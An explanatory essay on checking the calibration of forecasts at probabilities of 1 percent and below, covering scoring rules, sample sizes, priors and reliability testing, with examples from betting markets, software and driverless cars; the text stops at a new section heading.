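# Measuring calibration on rare events and very small probabilities

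## What does it mean for a one percent forecast to be correct?

A probability forecast, such as a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow or a 1 percent chance that a dam fails this decade, states how likely an event is before anyone knows whether it will happen. Much of the theory for grading these forecasts comes from meteorology. As early as 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, wanted every weather prediction to include a probability. Forecasters first check calibration, the agreement between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. This is fairly easy for ordinary probabilities but much harder at 1 percent and below, where people place many of the events they fear most, including great earthquakes and human extinction caused by artificial intelligence.

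CNN (2025) reported that in May 2025, prices on the betting markets Kalshi and Polymarket implied a chance of between 1 and 2 percent that Robert Prevost would become pope. The favourite, Pietro Parolin, was at 28 percent on Polymarket. The cardinals chose Prevost, and CoinDesk (2025) wrote that the bettors had got the conclave "very wrong indeed".

An event given a 1 percent chance can happen without the forecast being wrong. The election forecaster Nate Silver, a consultant to Polymarket, wrote that "one or two percent chances happen sometimes", especially when there are dozens of plausible choices (Silver, *Why didn't anyone predict the American pope?*). Suppose forty cardinals each have a 1 percent chance of becoming pope. There is then a 40 percent chance that one of them wins, and if one does, onlookers can point to a 1 percent forecast that seems to have failed.

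The result doesn't show that the bettors' forecast was sound, either. Silver thought they knew so little about the Church that they should have spread their bets more widely. But one outcome can shift the comparison between two forecasters. If a rival had given Prevost 10 percent, his election was ten times as likely under the rival's forecast as under the bettors' 1 percent, and a fair judge should multiply the odds in favor of the rival by ten. Had somebody else won, the judge should have shifted the odds towards the bettors, but only by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. A strong prior opinion of either forecaster can outweigh either shift.

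When an event happens, it counts more heavily against a forecast the lower the stated probability was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces an answer in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, put the chance of such a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent. The proof came in November 2026, which favors a rival forecast of 5 percent over Claude's by a factor of a hundred. Still, the better criticism is that Claude's reasoning did not account for the hint, in the question itself, that somebody might already have a proof.

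### Calibration belongs to a set of forecasts

Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, gives the example of someone who assigns a statement a 70 percent chance of being true. If the statement turns out false, the assessment may still have been sound, but if they assign 70 percent to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70 percent of the events they call 70 percent likely happen, and likewise for every other number they use. For 1 percent forecasts, about one event in a hundred should happen.

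This definition uses only the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so it doesn't require knowing the "true" probability of rain on a particular Tuesday. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Philip Dawid doubted that such a probability has practical meaning, since forecasters would have to agree on which other days were identical to that Tuesday in every relevant respect.

Calibration has to be judged over a set of forecasts, and the choice of set matters. Suppose someone makes 2,000 forecasts of 1 percent, half about sport and half about wars. Nineteen of the sporting events happen and one of the wars does. Overall that is 20 in 2,000, exactly 1 percent, yet the sporting forecasts were about half what they should have been and the war forecasts look ten times too high. In Dawid's framework, a tester may check almost any subset of forecasts, provided the choice doesn't depend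 on the outcomes. Forecasts of papal elections are hard to check because the natural set is tiny. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told CNN that he would expect conclave markets to be among the least well calibrated, because they get "a data point every decade or two".

The usual way to display calibration is a graph. One takes forecasts with known outcomes, groups those with similar probabilities, and plots the share of events in each group that happened against the group's average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the events happened less often than the forecasts implied.

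Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published the numbers for such a graph, from 85 forecasts of rain, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It rained 7 percent of the time when the forecast was below 20 percent, but only half the time when the forecast was 80 percent or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster had real information but should adjust the scale.

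The same table also shows how an ordinary calibration graph obscures small probabilities. The table's lowest group runs from 0 to 19 percent, so forecasts of 1 percent and 15 percent are counted together. Narrower groups would separate them, but a group near 1 percent needs hundreds or thousands of forecasts before it can be expected to include a handful of events. Small probabilities are also hard to see on the graph, because if it is ten centimetres wide, 1 percent is one millimetre from zero and 0.1 percent is a tenth of a millimetre from zero.

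### Telling likely events from unlikely ones

The base rate is how often events of a given kind happen overall. If it rains on 30 percent of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every day will be calibrated, but nobody will learn more from the forecasts than from the climate records.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses an imaginary conclave of 100 cardinals to show that a better-calibrated forecast can be less useful. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance of becoming pope, which is perfectly calibrated because exactly one of the 100 is elected. A second forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, who include the eventual pope, and about 0.5 percent to each of the other 95. This forecast is less well calibrated, because one in five of the "10 percent" cardinals was elected and none of the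 "0.5 percent" cardinals was. It is still more useful to someone preparing for the next papacy.

The second forecaster has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster who said 2 percent before every event that happened and 1 percent before every event that didn't would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. Dividing all of a forecaster's probabilities by ten doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change discrimination either. We therefore can't tell from a forecaster's success at identifying the likelier dangers whether their probabilities are ten times too low.

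### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Lower scores are better for both common rules as defined here.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 1 percent scores (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001 if nothing happens and (0.01 − 1)² = 0.9801 if the event comes. (Brier's original version added up the scores for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.)

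The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For the same one percent forecast, it is −ln 0.99 = 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and −ln 0.01 = 4.61 if it does. The score has no upper limit. If someone gives an event zero probability and it happens, their average score stays infinite however well they forecast afterwards. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared four sets of solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had an infinite average log score, but their Brier score of 0.184 was better than that of one of the other three sets, which scored 0.193.

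Both rules reward calibration and discrimination together. In the imaginary conclave, the forecaster who gave everyone 1 percent has an average Brier score of 0.0099, and the one who picked front-runners has 0.0085. Dimitriadis and colleagues split an average score into three parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, so it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for both forecasters. The first forecaster's miscalibration and discrimination terms are both zero, leaving a score of 0.0099. The second forecaster's miscalibration adds 0.0005 and discrimination subtracts 0.0019, so the second forecaster's score is lower, and therefore better, despite the worse calibration.

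Brier worried that earlier grading schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system", announcing something other than what they believed because it would score better. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this idea, in 1956.

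For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If someone believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, their expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes there is a 30 percent chance of rain expects a score of 0.21 if they forecast 30 percent, 0.25 if they forecast 50 percent and 0.30 if they forecast zero. The log score is also proper. The same person expects a log score of 0.61 if they forecast 30 percent and 0.69 if they forecast 50 percent.

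Scoring rules without this property are most harmful for rare events. Suppose a manager penalizes forecasts by the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome. Someone who believes an event has a 1 percent chance then expects a penalty of 0.0198 for saying "1 percent" and 0.01 for saying "never", so the rule rewards people for calling rare events impossible. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50 percent is hardly better, because forecasts of 0.1 percent, 1 percent and 40 percent all get the same score. Forecasting websites mostly avoid these problems. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel.

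A forecast of 99 percent "no" gets the same grade under either score as a forecast of 1 percent "yes", because they are the same forecast. This means that experiments can provide evidence on small probabilities even when no number below 50 percent appears in them. In many experiments, people pick the more likely of two answers and say how sure they are, and every "99 percent sure" is a 1 percent forecast that the chosen answer is wrong. The two statements still count as only one observation.

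### Why a factor of ten matters

The absolute difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent is 0.9 percentage points, which is small next to the 20 points between 30 and 50 percent. In relative terms, though, 1 percent is ten times 0.1 percent.

Odds make the relative difference between small probabilities easier to see. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, *p*/(1 − *p*). At 1 percent the odds are 1 to 99, which a bookmaker would quote as 99 to 1 against; at 0.1 percent they are 999 to 1 against. The logarithm of the odds, or log odds, turns ratios between odds into distances. With natural logarithms, 50 percent is at 0, 1 percent at −4.6 and 0.1 percent at −6.9. The scale is symmetric around 50 percent, so 99 percent is at +4.6. On this scale, 0.1 percent is about as far from 1 percent as 91 percent is from 50 percent.

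Which kind of error matters depends on how someone will use the forecast. Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion, and a $5 million safety measure would prevent it. If the probability of the accident is 1 percent, the expected loss (probability times cost) is $10 million, so the measure is worth buying. If the probability is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is only $1 million, so it isn't. The measure is worth buying only if the probability is higher than the cost of the measure divided by the loss it prevents, which here is 0.5 percent.

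Moving the forecast from 50 to 50.9 percent changes the expected loss by the same 9 million dollars, but the total is about 500 million either way, so the difference would change few decisions. For rare and severe harms, the probability above which precautions are worthwhile tends to be low, because the possible loss is so large compared with the cost of precautions. Near that threshold, an error that would be trivial in the middle of the scale can determine whether anyone takes precautions.

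Suppose two people forecast the chance of a particular accident in the coming year, one at 1 percent and the other at 0.1 percent, and no accident happens. The first gave that outcome a 99 percent chance and the second 99.9 percent, so it favours the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.009. Most years will pass without an accident whichever forecast is better. A single event has no true probability that anyone could look up, so saying that someone's 0.1 percent is "really" 1 percent can only mean that about one in a hundred of the events they rate at 0.1 percent happens.

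## How many forecasts does it take to check a probability of one percent or less?

One year without an accident hardly distinguishes an annual chance of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent, but several hundred such years would. Suppose a forecaster has made *n* forecasts about independent events, all with the same chance *p* of happening, and none of the events has happened. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the more surprising the record, and statisticians conventionally reject any value of *p* that would make it less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they cannot reject solves

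(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, if the reports cover more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3 percent, but not one of 2 percent. By the same rule, it takes about 300 forecasts with no events to rule out an event rate above 1 percent, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1 percent.

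If a forecaster gives each of 300 events a 1 percent chance and none of them happens, the result suggests that 1 percent was too high. Had the forecasts been accurate, we would expect three of the events to happen, and there would be only a 5 percent chance of none. If the forecaster had said 0.1 percent each time, the chance of none would be 74 percent, so the same result would be unremarkable. But it would also be consistent with a true rate almost ten times as high as the one stated.

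### Telling 1 percent from 2 percent

Suppose a critic suspects that events happen twice as often as a forecaster says. The critic and the forecaster agree in advance on how many forecasts to collect and how many events it will take to reject the forecaster's probabilities as too low. They want at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting the probabilities if they are accurate, and at least an 80 percent chance of rejecting them if events happen at twice the stated rate. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test.

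The number of events in *n* forecasts has mean *np* and standard deviation √(*np*(1 − *p*)), and when *n* is large its distribution is roughly a bell curve. The cutoff must lie 1.645 standard deviations above the mean for an accurate forecaster, and 0.842 standard deviations below the mean for one whose events happen twice as often. Both conditions hold when

*n* = [1.645 √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 √(2*p*(1 − 2*p*))]² / *p*²

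The formula gives about 15 forecasts for telling 30 percent from 60 percent, 800 for telling 1 percent from 2 percent, and 8,000 for telling 0.1 percent from 0.2 percent. For small probabilities, it is roughly 8/*p*.

The bell curve is a poor fit when the expected number of events is small, so it is worth redoing the sums with the exact binomial distribution. The Poisson distribution is a good stand-in for the binomial when *p* is small and *n* is large, and it makes the pattern easier to see. The chance of exactly *k* events is then

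e^(−λ) λᵏ / *k*!, where λ = *np*

This formula depends only on λ, the expected number of events. The test needs enough forecasts to expect about nine events if the forecaster is right and 18 if the critic is right, with a cutoff of 15. That takes about 900 forecasts at 1 percent and 9,000 at 0.1 percent. The bell-curve answer of 793 forecasts at 1 percent is somewhat too low. With the cutoff of 13 that it implies, the critic would wrongly reject about 6 percent of accurate forecasters instead of the intended 5 percent.

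The table gives the results to three significant figures. Its last column shows how many forecasts are needed to estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value with 95 percent confidence.

| Probability | Clean forecasts that bound the rate at this value | To tell it from double: bell curve | To tell it from double: exact binomial | To estimate it within a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 15 | 17 | 224 |
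| 1% | 299 | 792 | 905 | 9,510 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 8,030 | 9,060 | 95,900 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 80,400 | 90,600 | 960,000 |

The last column comes from setting 1.96 standard errors equal to a fifth of *p*, which gives *n* = (1.96/0.2)² × (1 − *p*)/*p*, or about 96 expected events. With that many events, the normal approximation is fairly accurate. If 95 events happen in 9,500 forecasts, the exact 95 percent interval for the rate runs from 0.81 to 1.22 percent.

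Larger errors are much easier to find. With the same error rates, it takes only 29 forecasts of 1 percent to detect that the events really happen 10 percent of the time, because two events in 29 would be suspicious. Detecting a true rate of 1 percent behind forecasts of 0.1 percent takes about 300. The opposite error, saying "1 percent" about events that happen 0.1 percent of the time, takes about 470 forecasts to detect, because the evidence is events that don't happen. One diligent person could plausibly collect enough forecasts to expose a tenfold error at 1 percent. At 0.01 percent, even a tenfold underestimate takes about 3,000 forecasts to detect.

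### Checking as the results come in

These calculations assume that the critic looks at the results once, at the end. In practice people check forecasters' records repeatedly, and a critic who runs an ordinary 5 percent test after every new outcome will eventually reject far more than 5 percent of accurate forecasters.

A sequential test avoids the problem by comparing the two hypotheses with a running product that starts at 1. The product doubles each time an event happens, because an event is twice as likely at 2 percent as at 1 percent, and is multiplied by 0.98/0.99 each time one doesn't. A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that if 1 percent is right, the product has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The critic can therefore check it as often as they like and stop when it reaches 20. Five events in the first 50 forecasts would be enough to get there.

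Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, also stops when the total falls low enough to clear the forecaster. For the same error rates as in the table, it needs roughly 400 to 600 forecasts on average to tell 1 percent from 2 percent, compared with 905 for the fixed test, though an unlucky run can take longer. At 0.1 percent, the average is still in the thousands.

A small sample is also more informative if all the forecasts are tested together instead of in groups. If a forecaster has said "0.1 percent" 200 times, "0.5 percent" 300 times and "1 percent" 500 times, the expected number of events is 0.2 + 1.5 + 5 = 6.7, and the actual number should follow a Poisson distribution with that mean. The chance of twelve or more events would be only 4 percent, so that many would count against the forecaster. This method can miss errors, because forecasts that are too high can offset others that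 are too low.

### Why real forecasts are worth less than their number

Independence is the assumption that fails most often. A forecaster who says "1 percent" on each of the last fourteen days before a deadline has made fourteen forecasts about one outcome. Forecasts that each of ten countries will enter a war are also related, because whatever draws in one country may draw in the others. The effective sample size is the number of independent forecasts that would carry as much information as a related set. When forecasts come in groups of equal size, a standard formula is

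effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of forecasts in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose someone makes 900 forecasts of 1 percent, ten for each of 90 international crises, and ρ is 0.2. The effective sample size is 900/2.8, or about 320. If the forecasts were independent, 900 would be almost enough to tell 1 percent from 2 percent, but these provide only about a third of the information needed. If ρ were 1, the effective size would be 90, and even if none of the events happened, the upper bound on the rate would be about 3 percent. ρ is hard to estimate because doing so requires observing how often rare events happen together. Weather services can pool forecasts over many places and days, and betting markets supply the largest samples, but related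 outcomes reduce the effective sample size in both cases.

Some relationships between outcomes make a forecaster's record look better than it should. Because a conclave elects only one pope, someone who knew nothing about the Church could give each of 100 cardinals a 1 percent chance at each of ten conclaves and add 1,000 perfectly calibrated forecasts to their record.

Rounding can make accurate forecasters look poorly calibrated. If a website accepts only whole percentages, "1 percent" may stand for any belief between 0.5 and 1.5 percent. If it also accepts nothing lower than 1 percent, forecasters must enter the same number for one in a thousand and one in a million. Suppose 1,000 forecasts are entered as 1 percent, but the forecasters' real beliefs are 0.1 percent for 900 of them and 1 percent for the other 100. If those beliefs are accurate, about two events should occur. Anyone who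 took the entries literally would expect ten and conclude that the forecasters exaggerate small risks about fivefold.

A floor can also hide errors. Suppose forecasters privately believe that half of the 1,000 events each have a 0.1 percent chance of happening and the rest a 1 percent chance, but the floor means that every forecast is recorded as 1 percent. If the true chance is 1 percent for every event, about ten will happen and the forecasts will look perfectly calibrated, even though half of the private beliefs were ten times too low. Testing 0.1 percent forecasts therefore requires a platform that accepts them and some reason to think that forecasters believe the numbers they enter.

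The choice of questions can also distort measured calibration, because people tend to write questions about events that somebody already thinks might happen. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 possible coups in some period take place, a base rate of 1 percent. If a website posts questions about only the 1,000 most newsworthy cases, and these include 50 of the successful coups, the rate among its questions is 5 percent. A forecaster who relies on history and says "1 percent" will look five times too low on the website, though 1 percent would be right on average for all 10,000 cases. Forecasters can also distort their own records by choosing which questions to answer. Someone who answers only when the news has made the outcome nearly certain can build up a long record of accurate 1 percent forecasts that is little evidence of their calibration on harder questions. Fixing the list of questions,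 and who must answer them, before anyone knows the outcomes protects against both problems.

Finally, the forecasters may change before the sample is complete. A forecaster who makes twenty 1 percent forecasts a year needs about 45 years to collect 905. In that time a person learns, a website's users come and go, and a company replaces its AI models. The overall rate may then be inaccurate for both the early and the late forecasts, as with the pooled forecasts about sport and wars.

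### What prior beliefs add

A Bayesian analysis combines the forecasting record with a prior, a distribution that expresses what someone believed about the event rate beforehand. One convenient family of priors is equivalent to having already seen some forecasts and their outcomes. Suppose Ann's prior is equivalent to one event in 100 forecasts and Ben's to one event in 1,000, so their initial estimates are 1 percent and 0.1 percent. After *n* forecasts with no events, Ann's estimate is 1/(100 + *n*) and Ben's is 1/(1,000 + *n*).

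After 30 forecasts with no event, the estimates have hardly changed, with Ann's at 0.77 percent and Ben's at 0.097 percent. After 300, they are 0.25 and 0.077 percent, so Ann's is still more than three times Ben's. They nearly agree only after about 3,000, at 0.032 and 0.025 percent. If Ann were more confident, with a prior worth ten events in 1,000 forecasts, her estimate would still be 0.77 percent after 300 forecasts with no event. Even with a few hundred forecasts, much of the estimate comes from the prior.

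The estimate still depends on the choice of prior, even among priors meant to express no opinion. One that treats all rates from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely gives an estimate of 1/(*n* + 2), or 0.33 percent after 300 forecasts with no events. The Jeffreys prior, also common, gives about half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites this disagreement as one reason to put real information into the prior. The paper also warns against using the 95 percent upper bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations, advising that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

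Adding up bounds from the rule of three can overstate the total risk. Suppose a plant has ten possible kinds of accident and has run for 300 days without any of them. The rule bounds each daily rate at 1 percent, so adding the bounds gives a total risk of 10 percent a day. But the absence of all ten accidents is also evidence about the total, which the same rule bounds at 1 percent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes more generally that the rule's overestimates compound when people combine probabilities, and proposes a different formula for that reason.

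*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how much a prior can affect the conclusions drawn from software testing. If a program has run for some time without failing, and the observer started with a flat prior on the failure rate, there is an even chance that it will run for at least as long again before its first failure. After a thousand hours without failure, the median time to the first failure is therefore another thousand hours. To reach a median of a million hours from the same test, the observer must have been confident in the program beforehand. In one of the paper's examples, the observer believed before testing that the program had a 46 percent chance of surviving a million hours.

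### Systems too safe to test

Engineers faced this problem decades ago because regulators require extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for systems in civil aircraft. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

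Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure is far too few for a good estimate.

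Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over the first six repairs. Extending that trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Repairs also make the earlier record weaker evidence, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault. Engineers then need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program. Similarly, a forecaster who changes methods after a bad miss needs a long new record before anyone can trust the new method.

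Engineers also hoped to build a very reliable system out of less reliable parts. If separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the chance of a joint failure is roughly one in ten billion per hour. Butler and Finelli consider the case where the true rate is one in ten million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and the engineers might take that as proof of independence while underestimating the risk several hundredfold. Butler and Finelli had reason to worry, because when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

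Something similar happens with arguments that have several steps. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied part of an argument that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven necessary components. Assuming the components were independent, they found that 95 percent confidence in the conclusion required 99.3 percent confidence in each one. By the rule of three, establishing a failure rate of 0.7 percent for a component would take about 430 trials without a failure.

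The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that they are 20 percent safer than human drivers, with 80 percent power, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

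All of this assumes that the cars and the way people use them stay the same, as Strigini observed in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. It also treats mileage as the only evidence of safety. Kalra and Paddock recommend also using evidence from simulations and tests of individual parts, though they doubt that it can remove the uncertainty before the cars go on sale.

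Ten years later, Waymo has nearly covered that distance. It reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers, or about three crashes instead of the expected 58. A difference that large is easy to detect with 58 expected events. But at the national death rate Kalra and Paddock used, only about three deaths would be expected over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of ruling out the human rate with 95 percent confidence.

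## How much do scoring rules reward an accurate small probability?

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe, but at small probabilities the reward for doing so can be tiny. Suppose a type of event happens 1 percent of the time and a forecaster always says "0.1 percent". The expected penalty is how much worse their long-run average score is than that of someone who always says "1 percent".

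Under the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty is the square of the error in the probability:

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

Forecasting 1 percent for an event whose true probability is 0.1 percent adds 0.009² = 0.000081 to the expected Brier score, compared with forecasting the true probability. Forecasting 51 percent for a fair coin adds 0.01² = 0.0001, so a one-point error about the coin is penalized slightly more than a tenfold error about the rare event.

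Under the log score, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the expected penalty for saying *q* when the true chance is *p* is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

For the tenfold error this comes to 0.0230 − 0.0090, or about 0.014. The two scores have different units, so it makes no sense to compare 0.014 with 0.000081, but we can compare it with the penalties for other errors under the log score. Saying "51 percent" about a fair coin gets a penalty of only 0.0002, so the penalty for the tenfold error is 70 times as large. The tenfold error is about as bad as saying "58 percent" about the coin.

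| True chance | Forecast | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |

A forecaster who says 0.1 percent when the true probability is 1 percent receives the same Brier penalty as one who says 1 percent when it is 0.1 percent, while the log penalty is about twice as large for the underestimate. But the log penalty for a tenfold underestimate is only about a tenth as large when the true probability is 0.1 percent as when it is 1 percent, because the events that expose the error are ten times rarer.

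### The break-even event rate

In practice nobody knows the true chance, only how many events happened. Suppose one forecaster says "0.1 percent" and another says "1 percent" about every question in the same set. The share of events that happen then settles who has the better average score. Under Brier, the two tie when that share is halfway between their forecasts, at 0.55 percent. Under the log score, they tie at the rate *r* for which

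*r* ln(0.01/0.001) = (1 − *r*) ln(0.999/0.99)

which gives *r* = 0.39 percent. For two fixed forecasts, then, choosing a scoring rule amounts to choosing a break-even event rate.

If one forecaster says "1 percent" and another says "0.1 percent" for each of 1,000 independent questions, the Brier and log scores disagree about who did better only if four or five events happen. In those cases, the log score is arguably the better measure of the evidence, because the difference between the forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the factor by which the outcomes favor one forecast over the other. If five events happen, the outcomes favor "1 percent" by a factor of 12, yet the forecaster who said "0.1 percent" has the better Brier score.

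The number of events is the only information a scoring rule can use from such a record. After 300 questions, the forecaster who said "1 percent" scores better under both rules if at least two events have happened. If 1 percent is the true chance, there is about a 20 percent chance that fewer than two will happen, and the forecaster who said "0.1 percent" will score better under both. A rule with a lower break-even rate would make that mistake rarer, but it would also favor "1 percent" more often when 0.1 percent is right.

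### Scores as weights on decisions

The difference between the two scores has a practical interpretation. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 1 percent, but a manager relies on a forecast of 0.1 percent. If a safety measure is worth buying only when the chance is above 0.5 percent, the manager will wrongly turn it down. If it is worth buying only above 5 percent, the manager would turn it down even with an accurate forecast, so the error does not change the decision.

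Now imagine one such decision for every threshold *c* between 0 and 1. Acting when no event comes costs *c*, and failing to act when it does costs 1 − *c*, which makes it worthwhile to act when the probability is above *c*. Essentially every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of these losses over all the thresholds. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace the result to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill and credit Mark Schervish with the most general version. If the forecast *q* is below the true chance *p*, only the decisions with thresholds between them go wrong, and each costs *p* − *c* on average. The expected penalty is therefore

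∫ (*p* − *c*) *w*(*c*) d*c*, from *c* = *q* to *c* = *p*

where *w*(*c*) is the weight on threshold *c*. The weights for the two scores are

- Brier: *w*(*c*) = 2
- log: *w*(*c*) = 1/(*c*(1 − *c*))

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so those below 1 percent get 1 percent of the total weight. The log score gives a threshold of 1 percent about 25 times the weight it gives 50 percent, and a threshold of 0.1 percent 250 times that weight. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that this is the same as spreading the weight evenly over log odds. Thresholds between 0.1 and 1 percent therefore count as much in the log score as those between 50 and 91 percent. In the Brier score, the higher range counts 45 times as much as the lower one.

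The economist Reinhard Selten objected to this feature of the log score, calling it an unacceptable value judgment that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously" (quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues). But equal weights are also a value judgment, and a poor one for people deciding about dams or reactors, because their decision thresholds may all lie below 1 percent. Selten's objection is stronger for extremely small probabilities, because the log score's weight keeps growing as probabilities fall to one in a billion and below, where few people have any decision to make.

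Plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold also avoids the need to choose weights. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues named these plots Murphy diagrams in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015). A forecaster whose curve is lower everywhere does better under every proper score. When Dimitriadis and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts, those of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration beat the Korean agency's in this way. If two curves cross, the ranking depends on which decisions matter.

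### Scores aimed at small probabilities

A score that stresses small probabilities needs large weights at low thresholds and small weights elsewhere. Buja and colleagues proposed a family of scores with

*w*(*c*) = *c*^(α−1) (1 − *c*)^(β−1)

Setting α and β both to 1 gives the Brier score, apart from a factor of two, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. If both are positive and β is larger than α, low thresholds get more weight than high ones. The weighted mean threshold is α/(α + β), so α = 1 and β = 99 would put it at 1 percent.

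MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a simpler score for somebody who forecasts earthquakes. Written so that lower is better, it is *q* if no earthquake happens and *q* − ln *q* if one does. Its weight function works out as 1/*c*, which grows near zero, as the log score's does, but not near one. If the forecaster raises the probability from one in a million to one in ten, they lose about 0.1 every time nothing happens. When an earthquake comes, the logarithmic part of their penalty is 2.3 instead of 13.8. (Tail-weighted scores apply a similar idea to continuous quantities such as wind speed.)

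Flores and colleagues count only thresholds within a chosen range. To compute their bounded Brier score, they move any forecast outside the range to its nearest end, take the Brier score, and subtract the score a perfect forecaster would get after the same adjustment. They applied it to models that predict breast cancer, because doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before they recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen. An older standard puts the threshold at 1.66 percent, and the US Preventive Services Task Force puts it at 3 percent. A model the researchers had trained for a 2 percent threshold had a much worse ordinary Brier score than the others, 0.0415 against 0.0263. Over the range from 1.66 to 3 percent, it had the best score of the four, 0.000545 against 0.000662, so a hospital that chose by the ordinary score would have rejected the most useful model for this decision.

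But such a score barely distinguishes between forecasts outside its range. The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, which means that reporting your true belief is never worse than reporting something else, but is sometimes no better. With a range of 0.1 to 1 percent, someone who believes the probability is 30 percent could report 2 percent and get the same score. The smooth scores have a milder form of this weakness. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers describe one centred on 25 percent that gives practically equal scores to a forecaster who always says 50 percent and one who always says 85 percent.

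### What happens when someone says zero

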